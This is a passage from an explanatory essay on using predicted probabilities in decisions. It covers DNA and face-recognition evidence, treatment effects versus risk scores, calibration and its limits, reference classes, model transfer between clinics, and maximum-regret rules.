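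It is less certain that every mistake by the program would need an explanation. A blurred frame or a man in a similar coat would explain some mistakes. For others, an engineer might only be able to say that the program is wrong 5% of the time, which seems more like the crowd figure. Smith's test would then give different results for two people with the same score, depending on how much the engineer could find out about each mistake.

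### DNA and face matches

DNA evidence raises this difficulty in real trials. Police sometimes compare a sample from a crime scene with a database and find a match, known as a cold hit, to someone they had no other reason to suspect. If one person in 100 million has the profile and 10 million people could equally well have left the sample, the probability that the matching person left it is about 0.91. A second person could have the same profile by chance, and Smith thinks this would need no special explanation. His test would therefore rule out conviction on a cold hit alone, although he leaves open whether that is a reason to reject such convictions or the test.

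Schmidt and colleagues use the same test but are more favourable to DNA software. They discuss the murder case against Martell Chubbs, in which a program called TrueAllele calculated a very high probability that he was the source of DNA from the scene, and argue that such results can sometimes have normic support. Some American appeal courts have also accepted cold hits as sufficient. A Missouri judge did so where the chance of another source was one in a quintillion, but still required the location, quantity and type of material to be inconsistent with casual contact, as evidence of how the DNA got there.

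In 2024 Detroit settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition match. The settlement bars officers from arresting anyone on a match alone. British police guidance similarly treats a match as intelligence to guide an investigation, not as evidence. Under both rules, officers need something else that connects the person with the crime, even if the software's threshold is raised from 0.8 to 0.9.

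One can support such rules without accepting Smith's theory. In the earlier example, where only 10 of 1,000 searches were for people in the database, about a quarter of the returned candidates were the right person. Checking where a candidate was on the day takes little effort compared with the harm of a wrongful arrest, so officers should check first, just as a doctor may order a biopsy before treating. This argument would no longer hold if face matching became accurate enough, but Smith's would still apply, at least to convictions, as long as a stranger could match by chance.

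Further evidence helps most when it is independent of the match. If officers in that example find a phone record that places the person at the scene, and such records are 20 times as common among right candidates as among wrong ones, the probability that they have the right person rises from 0.27 to 0.88. A witness who picks the same man out of a set of photographs may add much less, because the software selected him because he looked like the person she saw.

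## The view that a decision needs the effect of acting, not the likely outcome

A doctor treats a patient to change what happens to her, whereas a court's verdict can't change whether someone climbed a fence. Some researchers who study cause and effect therefore argue that an accurate probability of the outcome is not enough for the doctor's decision. The doctor needs to know the treatment effect, which is the difference in outcome between treating and not treating.

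### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, explain the distinction with two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds has to decide whether to take an umbrella to work, and an official facing a drought has to decide whether to pay for a rain dance. Taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so the first person only needs a forecast. The official needs to know whether dancing causes rain, which even a perfect forecast wouldn't show.

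They express this with a formula. Let X be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff. The gain from a small increase in the action is

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X).

The first term is the action's direct value for a given outcome. Estimating it requires predicting the outcome, since an umbrella, for example, is worth carrying only if it rains. The last factor, ∂Y/∂X, is how much the action changes the outcome, and estimating it requires evidence about cause and effect. This factor is zero for the umbrella because carrying one does not affect whether it rains. The first term is zero for the rain dance, which is worth nothing unless it brings rain.

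Most medical treatments involve both terms, but Kleinberg and colleagues think many public decisions are close to the umbrella. Their main example is hip and knee replacement, which is futile for someone who will soon die of something else, because recovery takes months. They predicted deaths between one and twelve months after surgery among older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme. Overall, 4.2% died in that period, but 24.2% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk did. In a simulation, giving that tenth's operations to eligible patients at lower risk avoided about 10,500 futile operations a year, but it also postponed surgery for about 38,500 people who would have lived.

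Even this example needs some evidence about effects. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself may have caused them. They also considered whether the riskiest patients might benefit most from a new joint. These patients had not had significantly more physical therapy, joint injections or doctor's visits for pain, which suggests, though only indirectly, that they would not benefit most.

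### Two patients and one drug

Suppose patient A has a 40% risk of a heart attack, which a drug would lower to 38%. Patient B has a 15% risk, which the drug would lower to 5%. The drug's side effects are as bad as 3 percentage points of heart attack risk. They outweigh A's 2-point reduction in risk but not B's 10-point reduction, so the doctor should treat only B, although A's risk score is more than twice as high.

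The table shows the results for 100 patients like A and 100 like B. It counts the side effects of treating 100 people as equal to three heart attacks.

| Whom the doctor treats | Heart attacks | Side effects | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Patients like A | 53 | 3 | 56 |
| Patients like B | 45 | 3 | 48 |
| Everyone | 43 | 6 | 49 |

A doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 20% treats only patients like A, which is worse than treating nobody. A threshold below 15% selects both groups and one above 40% selects neither, so no threshold on risk selects only patients like B. The formula a/(a + b) assumes that the doctor knows the losses from each action, and here the loss that treatment prevents differs between the patients.

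Let r₀ be a patient's risk without treatment, r₁ her risk with it, and h the harm of treatment on the same scale. The doctor should treat when

r₀ − r₁ > h.

This difference is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Researchers have to compare different people. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the two groups are alike on average. In ordinary hospital records, the treated patients are the ones doctors chose to treat, often because they were sicker.

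### Asthma and pneumonia

Past treatment can also distort a prediction of risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One program learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients.

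The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of them died after intensive care but 25% would have died at home. A model trained on the records would give them a risk score of 5% and be perfectly calibrated. If a hospital sent them home because of that score, they would lose the care that had kept their risk low, and 25% would die.

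The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers decided they were too risky to use on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. The networks might also recommend sending pregnant women home, for example, if those women had received aggressive treatment too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could see the weight and change it.

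Caruana and colleagues later used records of 14,199 patients to train a more accurate model whose parts people can inspect. It too predicted a lower risk for people with asthma, as well as for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, who may also have received earlier or more intensive care. An expert can remove or redraw these parts of the model, but has to rely on medical knowledge to do so because the records contain few asthma patients whom doctors sent home.

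In a talk, Caruana (2022) described the unrepaired model as good for health insurers but not for choosing treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen if the patient were not admitted.

### Models that do harm and stay accurate

If a hospital sent its asthma patients home, the extra deaths would at least show that the predictions were wrong. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a worse possibility, in which a model harms patients and then looks more accurate. Their example is radiotherapy that relieves symptoms in people with end-stage cancer:

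1. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all these patients, but wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects.
2. It builds a model to predict who will survive for six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have lower scores, because they die sooner.
3. It decides to treat only patients with high scores, for whom the side effects seem more worthwhile.
4. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours. In the example, it doesn't help patients with slow-growing ones at all.
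5. The patients who lose the treatment are therefore the ones it was helping. More of them die, as the model predicted.

With invented figures for 100 patients of each kind, the results could look like this:

| | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours get it | 60 | 25 | 0.68 |

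Fifteen more people die, but the AUC goes up because the scores now better separate patients who survive from those who die. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose a hospital starts giving an effective drug to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, none of whom received it before. Fewer of them have heart attacks, so their results become more like those of low-risk patients and the AUC falls. The hospital might then withdraw a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in each situation:

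| Whom the hospital treats using the model | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do badly | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do badly | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do well | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do well | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

A calibration check would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive and only 25% do. If the hospital then retrains the model on the new records, the model will predict 25% and be calibrated again, but the same patients will still go without treatment.

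Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result about calibration. For any group of patients,

change in outcome rate = change in share treated × treatment effect.

If a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, the left side is zero for every group. Either the hospital treats the group as it did before, or the change in treatment has no effect. In both cases, using the model has not changed the group's outcomes. A hospital that checks a model's scores against patient outcomes should therefore expect a useful model to become less well calibrated once it is in use.

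These proofs cover only two kinds of patients and a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, and an AUC can also fall because the patients have changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend measuring patients' outcomes directly, ideally in a trial that gives only some caregivers, chosen at random, access to the model. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a planned trial of this kind, which assigns 181 primary care practices to usual care, to a flag on patients at elevated risk, or to the flag plus prompts for the doctor.

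### The case against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) extend the argument from hospitals to public administration. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict people's future outcomes and base decisions about them on the predictions, such as COMPAS, the program in the *Loomis* case. Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. *Against Predictive Optimization* argues that the systems fail by these standards, and that each one should be considered illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids a set of common flaws.

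One flaw in basing decisions on predictions is that predicting an outcome doesn't show how to improve it. Suppose a defendant has a 30% chance of missing his court date because he has no car. Jail would get him to court, but a bus ticket might too, and his score doesn't show whether the ticket would be enough. Kleinberg and colleagues think public policy has many decisions for which a prediction is enough, as a rain forecast is for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues think such decisions are rare.

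A system may also be less accurate for some groups in ways that no change to the algorithm can fix. If an agency gives people a proper way to contest decisions, it loses much of the saving that justified automation. People may change their behaviour to get a better score without changing the outcome that matters. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues support the argument with a review of 387 reports, articles and other documents, and provide 27 questions that campaigners and developers can use to examine a system.

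The critique is most convincing where an agency has several possible responses and little idea which of them works. It is a weaker argument for returning to unaided judgement, because judges deciding on bail also make predictions, and Kleinberg and colleagues report that machine learning can greatly improve on their predictions. Judges may also be less accurate about some groups and may not know what effect a bus ticket would have. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) makes the more constructive proposal of designing and evaluating these systems as interventions, instead of concentrating on the accuracy of their predictions.

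### When risk is a good guide

Defenders of risk scores can reply that the two-patient example is unusual. Suppose a drug removes the same fraction k of everyone's risk. The benefit is then k × r₀, and the doctor should treat when

r₀ > h/k.

If the drug removes a quarter of every patient's risk and its harm is still 3 points, the doctor should treat anyone whose risk is above 12%. Patient A's risk falls from 40% to 30% and patient B's from 15% to 11.25%, so she should treat both. If she has only one dose, she should give it to A. A single threshold works for everyone here because patients at higher risk also benefit more. That was not true in the original example, where the drug removed a twentieth of A's risk and two thirds of B's.

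This reply works only if the fraction is similar for all patients and the harm of treatment doesn't increase much with risk. The score also has to estimate the risk without treatment, which the pneumonia model didn't do for people with asthma. To set the threshold, somebody has to know k, usually from trials. A hospital with a fixed number of places can manage without k, because it only needs to know who would benefit most.

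Bail comes close to meeting these conditions. A defendant in jail can't commit crimes outside, so for that period k is nearly 1, although jail may also affect what he does after release. Kleinberg and colleagues also list programmes for the young people at highest risk as a prediction problem. That example is less convincing, because they may not be the ones a programme helps most.

Even a well-understood drug may not fit the rule exactly. Statins work mainly by lowering cholesterol, so they should do less for someone whose risk comes from high blood pressure. *Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility* compared choosing patients by risk with choosing them by predicted benefit in a modelling study of Chinese adults. Among people aged 40 to 60, those who qualified only by predicted benefit had an average LDL cholesterol of 4.0 mmol/L, compared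 with 2.4 mmol/L for those who qualified only by risk, who had much higher blood pressure.

Higher-risk patients may benefit less from radiotherapy in one cancer and more in another. *Estimating Individualized Survival Benefit of Consolidative Metastasis‐Directed Radiotherapy Following Chemoimmunotherapy* used a model to estimate benefits for people with a cancer of the upper throat. Radiotherapy reduced the three-year risk of progression by about 21 percentage points for intermediate-risk patients, but by only 5 for high-risk patients. For cancer of the oesophagus, *Deep learning models based on CT predict prognosis* reports a clear benefit for high-risk patients and no significant benefit for low-risk ones. The oesophagus study did not randomly assign patients to radiotherapy, so other differences between them may explain part of its result.

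### Choosing people by risk or by benefit

Randomised trials offer a better test of whether people at higher risk benefit more. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, reanalysed five. The trials tested grants for very poor families in India, job training, smaller school classes, acupuncture for headaches, and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. For each person, Sharma and Wilder estimated the outcome without help and the effect of help.

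In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average, but the estimates were very uncertain. For job training, there was no visible relationship. Choosing people by risk tended to do better than choosing them at random, though never by enough to rule out chance. The trial of class sizes was the only one in which choosing by predicted benefit was clearly better than choosing by risk. In the others, the data were too limited to predict who would benefit.

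Sharma and Wilder then simulated a much better model by giving it information about each person's actual outcome. Choosing by benefit did significantly better in all five trials. It usually still did better when they biased the estimates to imitate ordinary records, or gave more weight to people at higher risk. A real model would not have information about outcomes in advance, so the simulation probably overstates the possible gain. But it suggests that the main obstacle is a shortage of good data about who benefits. They also accept that a government may want to help the worst off first, even if others would benefit more.

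*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gain from choosing patients by how much they would benefit from help. The field study followed 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Health workers contacted patients to help with problems such as medication, appointments and food. At first, every clinic's list ranked patients by their risk of needing emergency or hospital care. One group of clinics then switched to ranking them by how much the help would reduce that risk. The health workers didn't know which ranking they had.

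When Sheth and colleagues ranked the same patients by benefit and by risk, only 20.4% of those in the top third overlapped. Patients ranked high for benefit tended to have newer illnesses, refused prescriptions or recent trouble affording food, while those ranked high for risk tended to have several long-standing conditions. After the switch, patients in the clinics that ranked by benefit had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months than expected, a reduction of about half from 187.5.

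That effect is surprisingly large, because the health workers engaged only 31% of the patients. Sheth and colleagues estimate a reduction of 208.4 among those patients, which would account for about 64 of the 92.4. Both estimates are uncertain, but the rest would have to come from people the workers never engaged or from other differences between the clinics. The clinics weren't randomly assigned, and four of the five researchers work for Waymark, the company that ran the service and could profit from the algorithm. Both groups contained only patients whom a risk score had already selected, so the study supports using predicted benefit to rank high-risk patients but doesn't show what would happen if a programme ignored risk.

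## Whether the probability can be trusted in the case at hand

A clinic that ranks patients by benefit instead of risk still has to rely on a model's estimates. The usual test of whether those estimates are reliable is calibration, the match between scores and observed frequencies. Calibration does provide a guarantee, but a narrower one than many users assume.

### What calibration guarantees

Suppose a doctor knows nothing about her patients except a calibrated score for each. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, prove that she can do no better than act as if each score were the true probability. She cannot distinguish between patients who score 0.30, and 30% of them are ill, so the best action for a probability of 0.30 is also the best action for that group. The same holds for every other score, whatever the losses and available actions. Conversely,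 if treating the scores as true probabilities is the best policy for every possible decision, the model is calibrated.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) splits this guarantee into "no surprises" and "no regrets". If the doctor treats 100 patients who score 0.30, and an unnecessary treatment counts as a loss of 1, she expects a total loss of 70, and on average her loss is 70. She also has no reason to regret her rule, because no other rule based only on the scores would have done better.

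Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so in 2024 Hu and Wu proposed a measure of miscalibration called calibration decision loss. It is the most payoff that any user could lose by trusting the scores instead of making the best decision given the true frequencies behind them. The measure covers every decision whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The payoffs are limited to this range because doubling them would double the loss.

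Suppose a model gives everyone a score of 0.30 but only 15% of them are ill. The cost depends on the doctor's threshold. In this table the worse of the two errors always counts as a loss of 1:

| Doctor's threshold | Her choice at 0.30 | Best choice at 0.15 | Avoidable loss per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Treat | Treat | 0 |
| 0.20 | Treat | Do not treat | 0.06 |
| Just below 0.30 | Treat | Do not treat | 0.21 |
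| 0.50 | Do not treat | Do not treat | 0 |

The model's calibration decision loss is the largest of these figures, about 0.21. A clinic where every doctor has a threshold of 0.10 could use the model without losing anything.

Gopalan and colleagues show that nobody can estimate calibration decision loss from a limited sample, even roughly, without restricting the rules that users might follow instead of trusting the scores. Estimation becomes manageable if those rules are limited to corrections that keep the scores in the same order, as isotonic calibration does.

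The most popular measure, expected calibration error, has a similar problem. It is the average gap between the scores and the observed frequencies. Gopalan and Hu describe a population in which half the cases are always positive and half are always negative. A model that gives every case a score of 0.50 has an error of zero. If it gives the positive cases 0.501 and the negative ones 0.499, the error jumps to 0.499, although each score has changed by only 0.001. In practice, researchers group nearby scores into bins before comparing them with outcomes. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut warn in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) that the choice of bins can greatly change the result.

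### When predictions add up

A guarantee about averages over a population doesn't tell someone how a particular month of decisions will go. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, works out when predictions do foretell the total utility from a finite set of decisions. Let pᵢ be the prediction for event i, let yᵢ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let uᵢ(1) and uᵢ(0) be the person's utility in each case. Then

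Σ [yᵢuᵢ(1) + (1 − yᵢ)uᵢ(0)] = Σ [pᵢuᵢ(1) + (1 − pᵢ)uᵢ(0)]

as long as the predictions are calibrated on every set of outcomes that the person values equally. The left side is the utility she actually receives and the right side is what she can calculate beforehand.

In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 and getting caught in the rain without it is a loss of 3, so the threshold for carrying it is a 0.25 chance of rain. Suppose the forecast is 0.10 on 20 days of a month and 0.60 on the other 10. Someone who follows the threshold leaves the umbrella at home on the 20 days and expects to get soaked twice, for a loss of 6. She carries it on the other 10 days and expects four of them to be dry, for a loss of 4. If it does rain on two of the 20 days and six of the 10, her total loss is exactly 10, whichever days in each group were wet.

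If one of the 20 days were her wedding day, rain would bring a loss far greater than 3. She would then need forecasts that were also calibrated for days that matter as much to her, and she has only one such day. A forecast of 0.10 can't match the frequency of rain on a single day, which is either 0 or 1. Höltgen makes the same point about choosing a treatment for breast cancer. A model's good record gives a patient some reason to rely on its prediction, but she can't count on good and bad outcomes averaging out over many such choices, and she may be sensible to give more weight to the worst outcomes.

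The result also assumes that the model will be calibrated on future events. Höltgen supports this assumption with a bound on how often a sample will greatly understate a model's error. If a model's predictions are too high by 0.20 on average across a population, fewer than 4 in 1,000 samples of 500 cases would show an error below 0.05. A good record over 500 cases is therefore strong evidence for this assumption, provided the new cases come from the same population as the old ones.

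### What a calibrated score can hide

Suppose a model gives 1,000 people a score of 0.30 and 300 of them are ill. Half have a risk of 0.10 and half 0.50, but the model doesn't distinguish them. If an unnecessary treatment counts as a loss of 1 and a missed case as a loss of 4, the threshold for treatment is 0.20, so a doctor who trusts the score treats everyone, including the 500 people whose risk is below the threshold.

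| Whom the doctor treats | Unnecessary treatments | Missed cases | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Only the half at 0.50 | 250 | 50 | 450 |
| No one | 0 | 300 | 1,200 |

The model is calibrated throughout, and treating everyone is the doctor's best policy using only its scores. But she could avoid more than a third of the loss if she knew which half each patient was in. Simeone states that acting on a calibrated predictor is optimal among policies that depend on that predictor alone. A doctor who has also talked to the patient and read her file can often do better.

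Following up the patients wouldn't expose the problem unless someone compared the two halves, because the total loss would be 700, as the doctor expected. Whether the hidden difference matters also depends on her threshold. If both errors counted as 1, she would treat no one based on the score, for a loss of 300. Knowing about the two halves wouldn't reduce that loss, because treating the half at 0.50 would prevent 250 missed cases but add 250 unnecessary treatments.

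Real tools leave out information in the same way. The risk calculator behind the 1.7% cut-off for preventive breast cancer treatment counts how many of a woman's mother, sisters and daughters have had the disease. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) points out that the calculator ignores how old these relatives were when they developed it, and doesn't consider aunts or grandmothers. Two women could both get 1.5% even if one's mother developed cancer at 35 and the other's at 80. Their doctor, who knows the mothers' ages, has good reason to doubt that 1.5% is accurate for both women.

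A miscalibrated model can be more useful than a calibrated one. In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) imagine a place where it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always says 50%, which is perfectly calibrated. Another correctly says 0% or 100% on 99% of days. On the remaining days, it says 49% when the true rate is 51%, or 51% when the true rate is 49%. The second forecaster is slightly miscalibrated, but nobody would be better off using the first, whatever decision they faced.

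One remedy is to require calibration within many groups as well as overall, which computer scientists call multicalibration. If the two halves of the 1,000 differed in their medical history and that history was on the list of groups, a model that gave everyone 0.30 would fail this requirement, because the observed rates in the two halves would be 0.10 and 0.50. But Gopalan and Hu note that the available data and computing power limit which groups a developer can check.

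### Angelina Jolie's 87%

In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* about having both breasts removed as a precaution. She carried a faulty BRCA1 gene, and her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. She added that "the risk is different in the case of each woman". In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid uses her case to ask what such a number can mean for one person.

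The figure presumably came from data on women with the same mutation, as Höltgen notes. But Jolie also belonged to many other groups, such as carriers of her age and carriers with her family history, and the rate of cancer may differ in each. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and it also arises in Cohen's rodeo example. The probability that spectator A didn't pay is 0.501 if we treat him as a member of the crowd, but it could be much lower if we treat him as a man in the front row.

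The narrowest group that fits Jolie was not necessarily the best one for her doctors to use, because narrow groups often contain too few people to give a reliable rate. If records contain only 10 women who match her in every relevant way and eight of them developed cancer, the true rate could easily be 0.5 or 0.95.

Dawid concludes that there is no entirely satisfactory way to derive an individual's risk from group frequencies. He then starts with a probability for each individual and asks what those probabilities imply about frequencies in groups. This gives essentially unique values for individual risk, but only relative to a stated body of information, and usually nobody can compute them. For example, Jolie's risk given her gene alone would differ from her risk given both her gene and her family history. Dawid still thinks people can make practical use of individual risks if they know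 the pitfalls.

Höltgen, by contrast, thinks Jolie was right to treat 87% as her own risk, provided she understood that it depended on a method of prediction, as every probability does. He denies that the choice of reference class is a problem, because people can choose a method they expect to be calibrated on the cases they care about. That is good advice for a clinic that will see hundreds of carriers, but it helps Jolie less, since she had only one decision to make, about her own case.

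She could compare the plausible figures with her threshold. Suppose the risk ranged from 0.60 to 0.87 depending on the group. If she wanted the operation at any risk above 0.40, she could go ahead without deciding which group was right. If her threshold was 0.70, her decision would depend on the group, and she would have reason to look for more information first.

### Two good models, one patient

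Two models can be equally accurate overall and still give the same patient very different scores. Machine-learning researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and the statistician Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect in 2001. Whether a patient gets treated can therefore depend on which model her hospital bought.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, argue that people who agree on the data needn't accept this. Nobody can observe an individual's probability, but anyone can observe the average outcome in a large group, and that is enough to show that a model is wrong. Their procedure takes the group from the disagreement itself. For example:

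1. Model A gives 200 patients a score of 0.40 and model B gives the same patients 0.10.
2. The rate of illness among them can't be close to both numbers, so at least one model is wrong about this group.
3. Records show that 24 of the 200 were ill, a rate of 0.12.
4. The developers lower model A's scores for these patients by 0.28, which reduces its squared error for them by an average of 0.28², or about 0.08.
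5. They look for another large group on which the models disagree and repeat the steps until they can't find one.

Each correction improves a model, so the process has to end. Both models are then more accurate than before and agree about nearly everyone. For the patients in the example, a doctor with a threshold of 0.20 would now make the same decision with either model.

The procedure seems to fall short of a practical solution to the reference-class problem, although *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, a 2024 paper on treatment effects, describes it as one. It starts from disagreement between models, so it cannot help when two models both give 0.30 to the 1,000 people in the earlier example, even though neither distinguishes the half at 0.10 from the half at 0.50. It also needs groups large enough to estimate a rate, so a patient with a rare combination of symptoms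 may still get two different scores afterward.

### Moving a model to another clinic

A calibrated score can become wrong without any change to the model or the patient's test results. Take the clinic where 15% of patients are ill, and suppose a second clinic where only 5% are ill buys its model. Assume that the disease produces the same test results in both places. The new odds of illness are then the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two clinics' base-rate odds:

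new odds = old odds × (0.05/0.95) / (0.15/0.85) = old odds × 0.298.

A score of 0.30 means odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.429. Multiplying by 0.298 gives 0.128, which is a probability of 0.11. The other scores change as follows:

| Score from the model | True probability where 5% are ill | Where 15% are ill | Where 30% are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
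| 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

With a threshold of 0.20, the original clinic should treat patients who score 0.30 or 0.80. The clinic where 5% are ill should treat only those who score 0.80, and a clinic where 30% are ill should also treat those who score 0.10. In the 5% clinic, about 88 of every 1,000 patients would score 0.30, and 10 of those would be ill. Treating all 88 would give a total loss of 78, while leaving them untreated would give a total loss of 40.

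The correction is easy once the clinic knows its new base rate, but it isn't always appropriate. If the second clinic has fewer ill patients because its patients are younger, and the model already uses age, the scores may already be right, and correcting them would count age twice. The correction also fails if the disease has changed, for instance because a new variant causes milder symptoms. A clinic therefore needs to know why its base rate is different, and the surest way to find out whether the scores are still accurate is to compare them with outcomes at that clinic.

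### Neural networks and language models

In 2017 Guo and colleagues drew wide attention to overconfidence in the neural networks of the time. An overconfident image classifier might assign its chosen labels an average probability of 0.95 but be right on only 80% of the images. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the raw numbers by a constant before the softmax step. Developers choose the constant that makes the probabilities best fit a set of cases with known outcomes. In the first section's example, the raw numbers 2.00 and 3.70 gave a 0.15 risk of disease. Dividing both by 2 raises it to 0.30.

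Temperature scaling is still common, but a finding from 2017 doesn't show how well calibrated a particular model is today. The method also applies the same constant to every case, so patients with identical raw outputs from the network still get identical probabilities.

Recent measurements still show large errors in language models' confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found a wide gap between ten models' stated confidence and their accuracy, but they tested the models on very hard questions. The gap may be much smaller on everyday ones.

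*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns probabilities instead of text. Porcedda wrote 92 problems whose exact answers follow from the information in the question, such as counts or conditional probabilities, and presented them in 365 versions. Jev's error depended heavily on the form of the answer. Its average error was 0.08 when it gave a probability for a bare statement, 0.11 when it rated the truth of the same statement on a ten-level scale, and 0.24 when it chose between "True" and "False".

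An error of that size can reverse a decision. Porcedda imagines an automated agent deciding whether to approve a transaction, where a mistake means a loss of 100 and passing the case to a person means a loss of 45. If the "True" or "False" format gives a 0.632 probability that the transaction is sound, approval is the best choice, with an expected loss of 36.8. Porcedda's correction turns 0.632 into 0.40. Approval then has an expected loss of 60 and rejection has one of 40, so the agent should reject the transaction.

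This is a small study by one author, who fitted the correction to the study's own questions, so it may work less well on others, as Moon's did on a second set of trivia questions. The questions also test whether a model can calculate a probability from given figures, not whether it can estimate how likely it is to be right about a fact. Still, the differences between formats are a good reason to test a model with the exact wording and answer format an application will use.

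### Judging decisions by their maximum regret

The economist Charles Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, objects to judging predictions first and decisions later. Doctors usually act as if an estimated probability were true. Statisticians assess such estimates with standard errors and computer scientists by accuracy on test cases, but neither method shows how much worse off patients might be because the estimate is wrong, which Manski would measure directly.

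For a given true risk, the regret of a rule is the chance that the data lead to the wrong choice, multiplied by the loss from that choice. Maximum regret is the highest value this reaches over all the risks that the doctor considers possible. With losses of 1 and 4, a wrong choice for a patient with true risk r costs 5 × |r − 0.20|, so errors close to the threshold are cheap. If the doctor has no idea what the risk is, four simple rules compare as follows:

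| Rule | True risk that causes the most regret | Maximum regret per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0 | 1.00 |
| Treat no one | 1 | 4.00 |
| Treat if at least 20% of 10 similar past patients were ill | About 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Treat if at least 20% of 100 similar past patients were ill | About 0.17 | 0.04 |

When the true risk is 0.12, a choice based on ten records is wrong about 34% of the time, and each wrong choice adds a loss of 0.40, so the regret is 0.14. Ten records give a very poor estimate of the risk, but they are still far better than none.

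More records don't help if the model leaves out something important. In the example of the 1,000 people, treating everyone has a total regret of 250 compared with the best policy, or 0.25 per patient, and a million records would not reduce it. Suppose the doctor knows that the average risk is 0.30 and suspects that two equal halves differ, but doesn't know by how much. At worst, one half has no risk and the other has a risk of 0.60. Treating everyone then has a regret of 0.50 per patient, and treating no one has a regret of 1.00. If she has to choose between the two, she should still treat everyone, but she now knows that the regret could be as high as 0.50.

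Dominitz and Manski computed maximum regret for several common kinds of model in a population with four types of patient. A correct model with the right thresholds has a maximum regret of zero once there is enough data. The misspecified models, which can't represent the true pattern of risks, did far worse when any pattern was possible. When they assumed that risk never falls from one type to the next, the misspecified models' maximum regret was often close to zero, but only with suitable thresholds. The best threshold for a misspecified model may not be a/(a + b).

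They also found that a smaller sample sometimes leads to less regret than unlimited data. If a flawed model's estimate would fall on the wrong side of the threshold with unlimited data, random variation in a small sample will occasionally push it to the correct side.

The weakness of maximum regret is that it depends on what the doctor counts as possible. A doctor who allows for a group with no risk at all will get a higher figure than one who rules it out, even if both think such a group very unlikely. The assumption that risk never falls greatly affected Dominitz and Manski's results, and anyone using it in a real hospital would have to defend it on medical grounds.

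### Evidence for relying on a score

A hospital considering a model needs outcomes for its own patients, and it needs more of them when the scores are closer to its threshold. If the threshold is 0.20 and patients who score 0.30 really have that risk, the hospital needs to follow about 80 of them to be reasonably sure that their rate of illness is above 0.20. It needs about 290 patients for a score of 0.25, while a few dozen are plenty for a score of 0.80.

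If the score predicts an event that treatment can prevent, the hospital should collect patients' outcomes before its doctors see the scores. Otherwise a successful treatment will look like a mistaken prediction. The hospital can run the model in the background for some months while doctors treat patients as before, though the results will then describe risk under usual care.

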